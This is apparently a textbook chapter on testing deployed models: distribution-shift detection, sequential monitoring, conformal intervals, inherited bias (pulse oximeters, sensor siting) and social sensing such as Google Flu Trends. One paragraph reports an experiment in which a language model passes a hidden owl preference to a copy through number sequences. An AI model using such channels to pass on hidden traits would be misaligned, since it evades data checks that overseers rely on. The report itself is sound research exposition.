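A distribution shift is a change in the statistical pattern of the data between training and use. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks for a shift by comparing the share of readings at or below each possible value in two samples, and its result is the largest gap between those shares. If 60% of last January's readings were at or below 15 micrograms but only 45% of this January's are, the gap at that value is 0.15. With 720 independent readings in each month, the largest gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 0.07, but with only 38 in each, the threshold rises to about 0.31.

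The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test normally examines one quantity at a time. It could miss a change in the relationship between humidity and particle readings if each kept its usual distribution. Maximum mean discrepancy can compare several quantities together. It uses a function that scores the similarity of two records, from nearly 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones:

*squared discrepancy = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B*

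If the average within each sample is 0.6 and the average between them is 0.5, the result is 0.2. To judge whether that is significant, the city can randomly shuffle blocks between the two periods many times and count how often the result is at least 0.2.

A statistically significant shift in the data may do no harm. In one example from *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), the inputs to a model that predicts people's incomes changed substantially, but the model became more accurate. The paper counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points, the limit for chance variation in its samples of 1,280 cases, so a real drop of four points would count as harmless.

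A statistical test can also miss a harmful shift. In the earlier example of sensors that clog with smoke, the share of smoky hours in the record fell from 5% to about 1%, so the largest gap between the two distributions is only about 0.04. With roughly 1,000 hours in each sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would need a gap of about 0.06 to find a significant difference, even if the hours were independent. It would therefore miss the loss of four fifths of the smoky hours, the examples that matter most for alerts.

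Testing a model's inputs cannot show whether the correct output for those inputs has changed. If a bus depot switches to electric buses, the same traffic and weather will produce less pollution, and a model that forecasts from traffic and weather will predict too much pollution.

### Testing for harm directly

Some newer methods test whether a model's errors have grown. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for shifts that change performance by more than a chosen tolerance in a subgroup of at least a minimum size. Both thresholds were 5% in its simulations. A city could use it to find a district where forecasts had become much worse while average performance hardly changed.

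The main obstacle is the shortage of correct labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates a forecaster's error rate by using a second model to supply missing labels and a small set of true labels to correct that model's errors. Suppose the forecaster disagrees with the second model's labels in 10% of cases. Where true labels exist, the forecaster is wrong in 14% of cases but disagrees with the second model's labels in only 9%. Adding this 5-point difference to the 10% gives an estimated error rate of 15%.

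The method raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. A long period of low error can therefore hide a recent increase. For example, if the error rate is 10% for 100 days and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 15%. The guarantee also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, but two reference stations may not represent the valley where people burn wood.

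### Is one model really better than another?

Comparing models requires test data that is separate from the training data. If a city cuts its record into overlapping windows and randomly assigns them to training and testing, nearly identical windows will appear in both sets. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) measured this effect in a forecasting task with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. Creating the windows before splitting the data reduced the apparent error from 2.09 to 1.68, although the forecasts would have been no better in use.

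Time-ordered validation trains on earlier data and tests on later data. The city could train on January to September, leave a gap at least as long as the model's input window, and test on the rest of the year. Random splits can also change which model appears best. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) describes earlier research on a ship's fuel consumption in which this happened.

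Splitting data by time doesn't by itself show whether a model will work with new devices or people. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to locate a person walking in a mine from a phone's magnetic readings. Successive windows of 700 readings could start one reading apart and so share 99.86% of their data. Across 112 model configurations, the median precision was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 on new devices and 0.532 on new people.

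Differences between repeated training runs add more uncertainty. Platte and colleagues cite earlier research in which these differences regularly changed the ranking of methods. They therefore judge a configuration by its 5% quantile, the score that 95% of its training runs exceed. One configuration easily passed a test of its average score, but its 5% quantile was less than a tenth of the score expected from random guessing. A city that trains its forecaster only once could get one of those bad runs.

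A confidence interval shows the range of differences compatible with the data. To compare two forecasters, the city should calculate the difference in their errors for each test day, because the same weather affects both. Suppose the new forecaster's error is 0.7 micrograms lower on average over 90 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 3. If the days are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 0.1 to 1.3. If consecutive differences have a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens to −0.1 to 1.5, which includes zero, so the new forecaster may be no better.

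The result can also depend on the performance measure. In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, all the confidence intervals for the difference in accuracy between two models included zero. But one of the two was 13.2 to 18.0 points better on macro-F1, which gives rare activities as much weight as common ones.

### Correlations found by searching

The city's 100 sensors form 4,950 pairs. Even if all the sensors were unrelated, testing every pair at the 1% level would produce about 50 significant correlations.

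Autocorrelation makes this much worse. If each of two unrelated sensors has a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive hours, 720 pairs of readings carry as much information about their relationship as about 76 independent pairs. A test that ignores this would find a significant correlation in about 40% of unrelated pairs, or some 2,000 of the 4,950. Shared daily cycles create still more correlations, because traffic peaks at similar times across the city. A fault detector that predicts one sensor's readings from another's may therefore rely on a pair whose relationship soon disappears. Engineers can reduce the risk by removing the daily cycle, correcting for the number of pairs tested, and checking the selected pairs on data from a later month.

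A correlation can be misleading even when its p-value is very small. Platte and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between the configurations' rankings on the random split and on new devices, with a p-value of 0.0003. It came entirely from 16 configurations that had learned almost nothing and did badly on both. Without them, the correlation was −0.05.

The same research shows why a non-significant result does not prove that there is no relationship. When the researchers compared rankings of eight types of input, their test had only a 14% chance (a power of 0.14) of detecting a true rank correlation of 0.33.

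### Testing continuously

A city that tests a healthy model once a day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that ordinary tests assume a fixed sample size, whereas a monitoring system keeps testing until something looks wrong.

Methods that control false alarms over unlimited time often treat the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. Suppose a healthy sensor is equally likely to read above or below its neighbours' estimate, independently each time. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets half of the current total each time that the sensor will read above. The money grows by a factor of 1.5 after a win and halves after a loss, so its expected value stays the same. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. If the gambler wins the first eight bets, the total is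 about 25.6 units, and the operator can raise an alarm at the 5% level, however long the monitoring has run.

Farran's PITMonitor applies this idea to the accuracy of a model's stated uncertainty. In 10,000 simulated streams, it raised a false alarm during 2,500 stable samples 3.8% of the time. KSWIN, which repeatedly applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to recent data, did so 97.1% of the time with its default settings. ADWIN, an older method with no guarantee over the whole stream, had the best results. It raised false alarms 0.9% of the time and took an average of 27 samples to detect an abrupt change, compared with 77 for PITMonitor. PITMonitor also raises an alarm when a model's uncertainty estimates improve.

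CUSUM and related detectors usually offer a weaker guarantee, a minimum average time before the first false alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that if no sensor has changed and monitoring stops at the first alarm, every sensor reported is a false discovery, even if the alarm took 10,000 hours on average. They propose a limit on the false discovery rate that grows in proportion to the expected monitoring time instead. For example, a limit of 0.0001 per hour keeps the rate at or below 10% when monitoring lasts 1,000 hours on average.

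A stronger guarantee against false alarms makes detection slower. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) proves that if a method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its detection delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the length of the stable period before the change. In the paper's experiments, a method designed for late changes detected those that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples two to five times faster than earlier methods did. This method compares new data with a fixed reference set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that if the reference set keeps growing, readings from after the change enter it and make later readings look normal.

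These guarantees fail when consecutive results are not independent or otherwise interchangeable in order. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) monitored forecasts of the next 96 time steps. Two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so an error in one usually recurs in the next. In simulations where nothing changed, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restored the guarantee, but with hourly data that would mean one test every four days.

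All 135 runs on real data without added faults also raised alarms, although some of these may reflect genuine changes. Continually adapting the model to new data caused another problem, because the model absorbed a lasting change so quickly that its errors soon looked normal, while the original, unchanged model's errors remained high. The city could keep a frozen copy of its forecaster to detect such changes.

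### Conformal prediction for time series

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a range around a new forecast. Suppose the city tests a trained forecaster on 99 later hours and sorts the errors by size, ignoring their sign. For 90% coverage, it takes the 90th smallest error, say 12 micrograms. A forecast of 40 then has a range of 28 to 52. If the errors, including the next one, are equally likely to occur in any order, the range will contain the next reading at least 90% of the time on average. A reading of 60 would be unusual enough to investigate.

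Hourly errors do have a meaningful order, but the method often works anyway. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, prove that the loss of coverage is small when dependence fades quickly compared with the length of the calibration record. For a model trained on separate data that doesn't use earlier readings, the loss is at most about:

*hours until dependence fades / calibration hours + a term for any remaining dependence*

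If dependence is negligible after 48 hours and the city has 4,800 calibration hours, coverage falls by at most about one percentage point, from 90% to 89%. This result assumes the statistical pattern stays the same over time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) calls changes in that pattern a more serious problem than dependence. One response is to give recent errors more weight than old ones. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) describes earlier research that did this and proposes learning the weights instead.

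Suppose only 85% of readings fall within the 90% ranges during the next month. With 720 independent test hours and 4,800 calibration hours, the standard error would be 1.2 percentage points, so a shortfall this large would be unlikely to occur by chance. If the misses clustered as strongly as the readings in the earlier example, the standard error would be about 5.2 points, and chance could easily produce the same shortfall. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) estimates the standard error from how much coverage varies between blocks of calibration data. It also shows that the usual normal approximation can fail when correlations fade very slowly.

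Ranges can have good average coverage but fail during pollution episodes. If 5% of hours are smoky, ranges that miss every smoky reading but contain 95% of the others still cover about 90% of readings overall.

### Bias and dishonesty

A significance test can't show that a measurement is unbiased. If all 100 sensors read 5 micrograms too high, the differences between neighbours stay the same, and so do their p-values. Comparing the sensors with a reference instrument can expose the bias, but testing only whether their readings correlate is not enough. Even the faulty analyser in Manchester would have produced a very small p-value in such a test.

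A test can't prove that data are genuine either, since someone who knows how it works can fabricate data that pass it. For example, a contractor could fill in a missing week by copying the previous week's readings and adding a little noise. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would show almost no difference between the two weeks, even though nobody measured the air in the second.

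## How does a model inherit bias from its data?

A model inherits bias when it reproduces a systematic error or a gap in coverage from its training data. The example city's forecaster did this when it kept predicting clean air at the bus depot after a year of low readings from sensor 41. The same can happen to a whole district or group of people when an instrument works less well on some people, sensors are more common in some places, labels are consistently wrong in one direction, or a model's own decisions determine what gets measured next.

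### An instrument that works less well on some people

A pulse oximeter estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen by shining red and infrared light through a finger and comparing how much of each the blood absorbs. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, also absorbs some of this light. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found in an experiment on live pigs that red-light absorption responded less to changes in oxygen in pigmented skin. This resembles a gain fault whose size depends on the wearer, and it makes a fall in oxygen look smaller than it is.

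Hospitals can check an oximeter against a sample of arterial blood. US hospital records show how often the blood sample revealed a dangerously low oxygen level, below 88%, when the oximeter showed 92 to 96%:

| Records | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, January to July 2020 | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Intensive care in 178 hospitals, 2014 to 2015 | 17.0% | 6.2% |

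Most later studies have similar findings. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation of arterial oxygen saturation*, a systematic review, covers 18 studies of past hospital records. All but one found errors related to ethnicity, and the exception had only 194 patients. In *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, which used Covid-19 records from 186 hospitals, oximeters missed a dangerously low oxygen level at least once in 18.3% of Black, 20.9% of Hispanic and 13.0% of White patients.

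In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin colour with a light meter because race is a crude proxy for it. They tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had supplied for home use during the pandemic. All 903 patients were in intensive care, where poor circulation may have affected the readings. At the same true oxygen level, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

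This small difference had a large effect on diagnosis. Patients at home were told to seek help at a reading of 94% or lower. When the true level was 92% or lower, depending on the device, the reading was above 94% in 1.2 to 26.9% of cases on light skin and in 7.6 to 62.2% on dark skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin.

Root mean square error, the usual measure of accuracy, can hide such a difference. Suppose the true level is 92% and a device's readings have a standard deviation of 2 points within each group, but average 0.75 points too low on light skin and 0.75 points too high on dark skin. The root mean square error is about 2.1 for both groups, yet readings exceed 94% about 8% of the time on light skin and 27% on dark skin. Martin and colleagues likewise found no consistent pattern in this measure across skin tones.

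A model trained on oximeter data can inherit the oximeter's errors. *Deep learning for obstructive sleep apnea diagnosis based on single channel oximetry* (Levy, Álvarez and colleagues, 2023) presents OxiNet, a neural network that estimates how often a sleeper's breathing stops or becomes shallow. Its F1 score was 0.80 for White participants and 0.66 for Black participants in one test dataset, and 0.78 and 0.71 in another. The researchers suggest that oximeter error may explain the gap, but they also point to the small number of participants from minority groups in such datasets. Their results can't separate the two causes.

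Leaving race out of a model's inputs doesn't remove this kind of bias, because the readings carry information about race. *Bias in vital signs* trained models to predict patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level. The models scored 0.72 with oxygen readings from a pulse oximeter and 0.60 with readings from an arterial line, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

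Regulation has been slow to change. According to Martin and colleagues, the current international standard requires tests on only ten people, sets no requirement for skin tone and relies on root mean square error. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), draft guidance from the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends testing at least 150 participants of varied skin tones. But it would accept a difference of 1.5 percentage points across a wide range of skin tones, as large as the biggest difference in the English study. The guidance would not be binding even in its final form. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is only a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

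### Sensors where people can afford them

Low-cost air sensors in the United States are often in richer, mostly White areas, according to *Data‐Driven Placement of PM2.5 Air Quality Sensors in the United States*. *Unified calibration and spatial mapping of fine particulate matter data* (2024) measured the pattern in Baltimore by comparing two sensor networks. The median house price was $53,500 higher, and the median monthly rent $332 higher, near sensors made by PurpleAir, which sells to the public, than near those of a network called SEARCH. PurpleAir's sensors also covered a narrower range of house prices and left out the city's southeast corner. The comparison doesn't show how well either network represents Baltimore as a whole.

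Uneven placement affects a model because training usually gives every reading the same weight. Suppose the example city has 90 sensors in the east, where the air averages 10 micrograms, and 10 in the west, where it averages 25. Half the residents live on each side. A very simple model that predicts one value for the whole city would minimise the squared error by predicting 11.5, which is 1.5 too high in the east and 13.5 too low in the west. The average error is 2.7 across the sensors but 7.5 across the residents. If the city tested the model on its own network, it would see only the smaller figure.

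A model that is given the district of each reading can learn a separate pollution level for the west, although from fewer examples. There are no readings from the valley where people burn wood, so the model has to apply what it learned elsewhere. If cold evenings have little effect on pollution in the rest of the city, the model will probably predict clean air in the valley even when residents light their stoves.

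### Why 100,000 volunteers can be worth 44 random people

Data from people can have the same coverage problem, and a very large sample doesn't solve it. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that shows why. Suppose 100,000 of the city's one million residents rate the air through the app, and the city uses their average to estimate what all residents think. If each resident is assigned a 1 for taking part and a 0 otherwise, the error in the average equals the covariance between these values and the ratings that all residents would give, divided by f, the share of residents who take part.

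The covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)), and that of the ratings is σ. Dividing by f gives:

*error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ*

Here f is 0.1, so the square root is 3. If ρ is 0.05, the error is 0.15σ. With a correlation this small, users' ratings differ from other residents' by only about a sixth of a standard deviation on average. But if σ is 1 point on the five-point scale, the average is wrong by 0.15 points, far more than the 95% margin of error of about 0.006 points given by the usual formula for a random sample.

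Setting this error equal to σ/√n, the typical error of a random sample of n people, gives the number of random respondents that the app's users are worth:

*effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.0025) ≈ 44*

Recruiting another 100,000 users with the same correlation would raise this only to 100. Reducing the correlation to 0.005 would raise it to about 4,400 without any new users. Population size also matters. In a country of 100 million, 100,000 users with a correlation of 0.05 would give less information than one random respondent. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) similarly describes quantity as a highly inefficient way to overcome poor quality in passively collected social data.

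This happened on a large scale during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2021 a survey run with Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week from US adults, and a Census Bureau survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. Valerie Bradley and colleagues reported in *Nature* that year that in May the surveys overestimated the share of adults with a first vaccine dose by 17 and 14 percentage points, respectively. An Axios-Ipsos poll of only about 1,000 people was much closer to the official count.

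The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is about 0.5 when the population is evenly split. With an error of 0.17, the Facebook survey's weekly sample was therefore about as accurate as a random sample of nine people, since (0.5/0.17)² is about 9. Because the sample was about 0.1% of US adults, a correlation of about 0.01 was enough to cause that error.

The identity doesn't show whether a new survey has this problem. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out that nobody can estimate the correlation from the sample alone, because it depends on people who didn't take part. Researchers have to calculate it afterwards using a reliable benchmark, such as the official vaccine count.

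*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the analysis of the vaccine surveys, also objects that the calculated correlation reflects every error in a survey, including false answers and badly worded questions. An increase in the correlation therefore doesn't prove that the sample has become less representative. The reply also argues that the correlation is a poor guide to whether a survey can track trends. If the app's average is 0.15 too low in both January and June, the change between them is still correct. This depends on the same kinds of people using the app in both months.

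### Labels that carry someone else's error

Sleep researchers count breathing disturbances to grade the severity of sleep apnoea, and these counts can become training labels. Under some scoring rules, a disturbance counts only if the pulse oximeter shows a large enough fall in oxygen. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) describes a study of two large groups of participants by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital system. The researchers identified disturbances from airflow, then checked how many came with a 4% fall in oxygen. The share was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one group and 20% lower in the other. If 50 of every 100 disturbances counted for White participants, only about 40 would count for Black participants.

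Levy and colleagues trained OxiNet on data from one of these two groups and tested it on the other. Their labels followed a different rule, which also counts some disturbances that wake the sleeper, so the 20% figure may not apply to those labels. But the oximeter still influenced both the inputs and the labels, as sensor 41 does in the example city. The model can therefore score well while missing the same disturbances as the oximeter, so the gap in OxiNet's F1 scores could be an underestimate.

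Labels from another model can spread errors in the same way. Suppose the city uses an existing model to label photographs for smoke, and this model misses 10% of plumes by day and 40% at dusk. A new model that scores 100% against these labels will still miss 40% of the plumes at dusk. Adding more photographs would not help, because the existing model's mistakes at dusk are consistent.

Repeatedly training models on other models' output can also remove rare cases. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Suppose the city fits a normal distribution to 100 air-quality readings, using their average squared distance from the mean as the variance. It then draws 100 artificial readings from that distribution, fits a new distribution to those, and repeats. Each round multiplies the variance by 0.99 on average, so after 100 rounds it has fallen to about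 37% of its original value. The extreme readings, which in air-quality data come from smoky hours, disappear first. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that errors can stay limited if the artificial data is added to the original data instead of replacing it.

Checking model-generated data for visible errors may not be enough to stop a model from inheriting bias. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a language model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on these sequences. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models. The experiment used language models, so it doesn't show that forecasting models pass on errors in this way.

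### When a model decides where to measure

Suppose the city has a van with a pollution sensor. Each morning, software sends it to the harbour or the hillside, choosing each district with a probability equal to its share of the pollution episodes recorded so far. Episodes occur on 50% of days at the harbour and 40% on the hillside, so the harbour should have about 56% of the records.

However, a district with more records gets more visits, and these produce more records. If both districts start with 10 records, the expected growth follows this formula:

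*hillside records / 10 = (harbour records / 10)^0.8*

The exponent is the ratio of the two rates, 40/50. When the harbour has 1,000 records, the hillside has about 400. The harbour's share is then 72%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. Although every record is correct, choosing where to measure turns a small difference between the districts into a large one.

The same loop can create a difference in the records even when both districts have the same rate. If each district starts with one record, the harbour's share of the records can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, with every value equally likely. So there is a 20% chance that luck alone in the first few weeks leaves one district with more than 90% of the records.

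Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues used this type of model in 2018 to study software that sends police to areas with high recorded crime. They found that reports from residents, which don't depend on where the police go, weaken the loop but don't remove it. Adjusting each record for the probability of the visit that produced it removes the loop. If the van had a 25% chance of going to the hillside, an episode it finds there should count as four. On average, each district then gains records at its true rate. The adjustment works only if the van always has some chance of visiting every district.

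### When a measured difference is real

A difference between groups in the data may be real, so it doesn't prove that the data is biased. *Leveraging Citizen Science and Low-Cost Sensors to Characterize Air Pollution Exposure* cites decades of evidence that poorer communities and people of colour in the United States are more likely to live near freeways and factories and breathe more polluted air. If a city forced its model to predict the same average pollution for every district, the predictions would hide the extra pollution from the people who breathe it.

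A measured difference has two parts:

*measured gap = real gap + difference in average measurement error*

An independent instrument can separate a real difference between groups from sensor error, provided that its own errors don't differ between the groups. Suppose a city's sensors show 8 micrograms more in the west than in the east. Staff place reference instruments beside sensors in both districts and find that the sensors read 3 too high in the damp west and 1 too high in the east. Sensor error therefore accounts for 2 of the 8 micrograms, and the real gap is 6.

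*Citizen Science in Air Pollution Monitoring*, a review, describes a case in which the difference in pollution between communities appears to be real. Residents of eight disadvantaged communities in southern California ran 22 PurpleAir sensors outside their homes for six months. Researchers applied the EPA's correction formula and checked two of the sensors beside official monitors, where the correction raised R² from about 0.5 to above 0.8. Communities with more poverty and more Black and Hispanic residents still had significantly higher pollution than richer areas nearby. Several of the most polluted spots were near freeways and warehouses, which are known sources of diesel fumes. But only two sensors were checked directly, and all 22 were in disadvantaged communities, so the comparison with richer areas must depend on other measurements.

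By contrast, the sleep study found no comparable racial difference when it scored disturbances by the heart's response instead of by oxygen. This suggests that much of the gap came from the oxygen-based scoring.

In Black participants, the heart-rate score was associated with later heart disease or death in both groups, while the oxygen scores had no significant association. This gives the heart-rate score some support, although the non-significant result is weak evidence against the oxygen scores.

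### What the remedies assume

Reporting errors separately for each group would have exposed most of the problems above. This requires ground truth for every group and enough of the cases the device is meant to detect. If a device misses 3 of 10 real cases in a small group, the miss rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Even in Martin and colleagues' study of 903 patients, only 3% of the oxygen measurements were below 88%. Reports should also show missed cases and false alarms at the threshold where people act, not only the root mean square error.

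Few manufacturers report results this way. According to Sleep Review, researchers searched the US clearance documents of pulse oximeters for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, although in 2013 the FDA had recommended testing on diverse skin tones.

Reweighting gives more influence to groups with too little data. Each reading gets a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the sample. In the city with 90 sensors in the east and 10 in the west, a western reading gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and an eastern one 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted average is 17.5, which is correct for a population split evenly between the districts.

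This makes the estimate noisier, because so much depends on ten sensors. A common formula for the effective sample size is:

*(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights = 100² / 278 ≈ 36*

After reweighting, the 100 sensors estimate the average about as precisely as 36 equally weighted ones would. Reweighting also assumes that the western sensors represent the west. If all ten are in the west's cleanest park, reweighting gives their error more influence on the average. The Facebook survey had the same weakness. Its organisers weighted the responses by age and sex, but vaccinated people were apparently more likely to respond even among people of the same age and sex.

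Reweighting can't correct for the valley's absence from the sample, because calculating a weight for a share of zero would require dividing by zero. Giving extra weight to a district that seems similar works only if it is similar, which the city can't check without measuring the valley. The Internet Governance Forum's *Best Practices Forum on Internet of Things Big Data Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a draft policy report, says that weighting can compensate for incomplete data in some cases, but that analysts should always recognise the data's limits.

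Recalibration corrects the readings and works best when the error is consistent within each group. Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli (2022) tested this on 218,000 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements in *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction*. The oximeters read 2.60 percentage points too high on average for Black patients and 1.58 for White patients. Errors of more than 10 points were also more common for Black patients (8.1% compared with 4.9%).

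Subtracting a fixed amount from the readings removes the difference in average error but not the difference in spread. The next table shows what happens when a low reading triggers an alert and the threshold is then raised for Black patients only.

| Patients | Alert below | Dangerously low levels found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black | 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
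| Black | 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

The higher threshold finds almost as many real cases as for White patients, but also causes more false alarms. A correction based on race would also treat people with very different skin tones alike, which may account for some of the spread.

Better instruments avoid this trade-off. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* tested a prototype that uses lasers instead of ordinary light-emitting diodes, and found almost no difference in its measurements between dark and light skin. It was only a pilot study, and the FDA had not approved the device for clinical use.

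Recalibrating air sensors can create a different bias. *A dynamic spatial filtering approach to mitigate underestimation bias* (2022) shows that the standard method, which fits a regression line to readings taken beside a reference instrument, underestimates pollution peaks. A district with frequent smoke would be affected most. The paper's alternative combines readings from neighbouring sites and maps the uncertainty of its estimates, so a city can put new sensors where uncertainty is highest. This assumes that pollution varies across unmeasured areas much as it does between existing sensors.

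*Data-Driven Placement* uses an algorithm to choose sensor sites that balances capturing extreme pollution against covering poorer and non-White areas. In St. Louis, Houston, Boston and Buffalo, the algorithm placed more sensors in historically low-income and non-White neighbourhoods with known pollution problems. Any such method needs an estimate of past pollution at places without sensors, and that estimate may be wrong in the places that most need a sensor.

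The example city could avoid relying on such estimates by choosing some sites at random from the whole map, including the valley. It could also survey residents at random, and a survey of 44 would be about as accurate as the ratings from 100,000 app users if nearly everyone selected took part.

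## How far can data from people be trusted?

Social sensing is the use of data that people produce, such as phone data showing where traffic is slow, residents' posts about flooded streets, volunteers' recordings of street noise, and web searches for remedies by people with a fever. It can cover places and events that fixed sensors miss, but people are not calibrated as instruments are.

A false report can start in several ways, which the example city would need to treat differently.

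| Kind of error | Example | Effect of collecting more reports |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A resident smells a barbecue and reports a house fire | Usually helpful, if other people report independently |
| Repeated rumour | Forty people share one post about a fire that never happened | The rumour looks better supported |
| Changed behaviour | After a news story about asthma, residents give the same air lower ratings | The wrong average looks more precise |
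| Coordinated lie | One person uses fifty accounts to report smoke beside a rival's restaurant | Helpful only if honest reports arrive faster than false ones |

These errors add to the problem of unrepresentative participation. Even if every resident used the app, a rumour or news story could distort the results.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating flu activity in the United States from people's searches. According to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, the company compared 50 million common queries with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on doctor visits for flu-like illness. It built a model called Google Flu Trends from the 45 queries that matched best, and early reports put its accuracy at 97%. The CDC figures usually arrived about two weeks late, so a faster estimate would have been useful.

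Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the normal flu season, and Google revised the model that year. From August 2011 to September 2013, the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They exceeded the official level by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season and were more than double that level at one point in the following season. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

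One explanation is that Google tested 50 million queries against only 1,152 official data points, so some were bound to match by chance. The developers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which is popular in the same months as flu. A model that partly tracked winter would miss a pandemic in spring, but tracking winter doesn't explain why the later estimates were nearly always too high.

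*Social media* attributes Google's overestimates of flu to news coverage, which made healthy people search for flu, and to the model's inability to tell flu from illnesses with similar symptoms. News can have this effect. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* found that forecasts of flu searches were inaccurate in six weeks, including the week when searches peaked, and official flu cases showed no matching rise. But such spikes are short, whereas Google's overestimates lasted two years. The revised model had also handled data from earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu.

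Google's changes to its search engine explain the duration better. The company announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both features could have led more people to search for flu without any increase in illness. The model's errors rose and fell with searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold. This evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 queries.

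Google could have reduced the errors in Google Flu Trends without knowing their cause, since one week's error helped predict the next. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, trained a random forest to correct each estimate using the previous three weeks of Google and official figures. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 44% over five seasons and by 80% in 2012–13.

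The searches still contained useful information. A model that combined them with delayed CDC figures had an average error 52% lower than Google Flu Trends alone and 25% lower than a model using only the CDC figures. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* also found that adding searches to a continually updated model based on past flu levels reduced its error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on the length of the training period. In *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers about the case, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) argue that such failures are not inherent to big data.

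If the example city adds a large "report smoke" button to its app, reports may double while the air stays the same. The city should therefore record changes to the app as it records sensor replacements, and check after each one whether the reports still relate to reference measurements in the same way.

### Truth discovery

Majority voting is the simplest way to resolve conflicting reports from residents, but it means several careless people can outvote one careful person. Truth discovery, which Saha and colleagues adapted to chemical sensors, avoids this by giving more weight to sources it estimates to be reliable.

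*On Truth Discovery in Social Sensing* (Wang, Kaplan and colleagues, 2012) presents a method for yes-or-no events, such as whether there is litter at a given place. The method assumes that people report problems but don't report their absence. For each source, it estimates the chance that the source reports an event that is real and the chance that it reports one that is not. It also estimates how common real events are.

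Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fire in a certain street before anyone reports one. A resident reports 40% of real fires but also makes a false report in 5% of cases without a fire, so she is eight times likelier to report a true event than a false one. Her report changes the odds as follows:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of a report if true / chance of a report if false)*

A probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 2, which is a probability of 2/3, or 67%.

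The method also counts silence as evidence. If a second resident with the same habits reports nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.6/0.95 and the probability falls to 56%. This makes sense if that resident was in the street, but the method doesn't record where people were, so it also counts silence from people who never went there.

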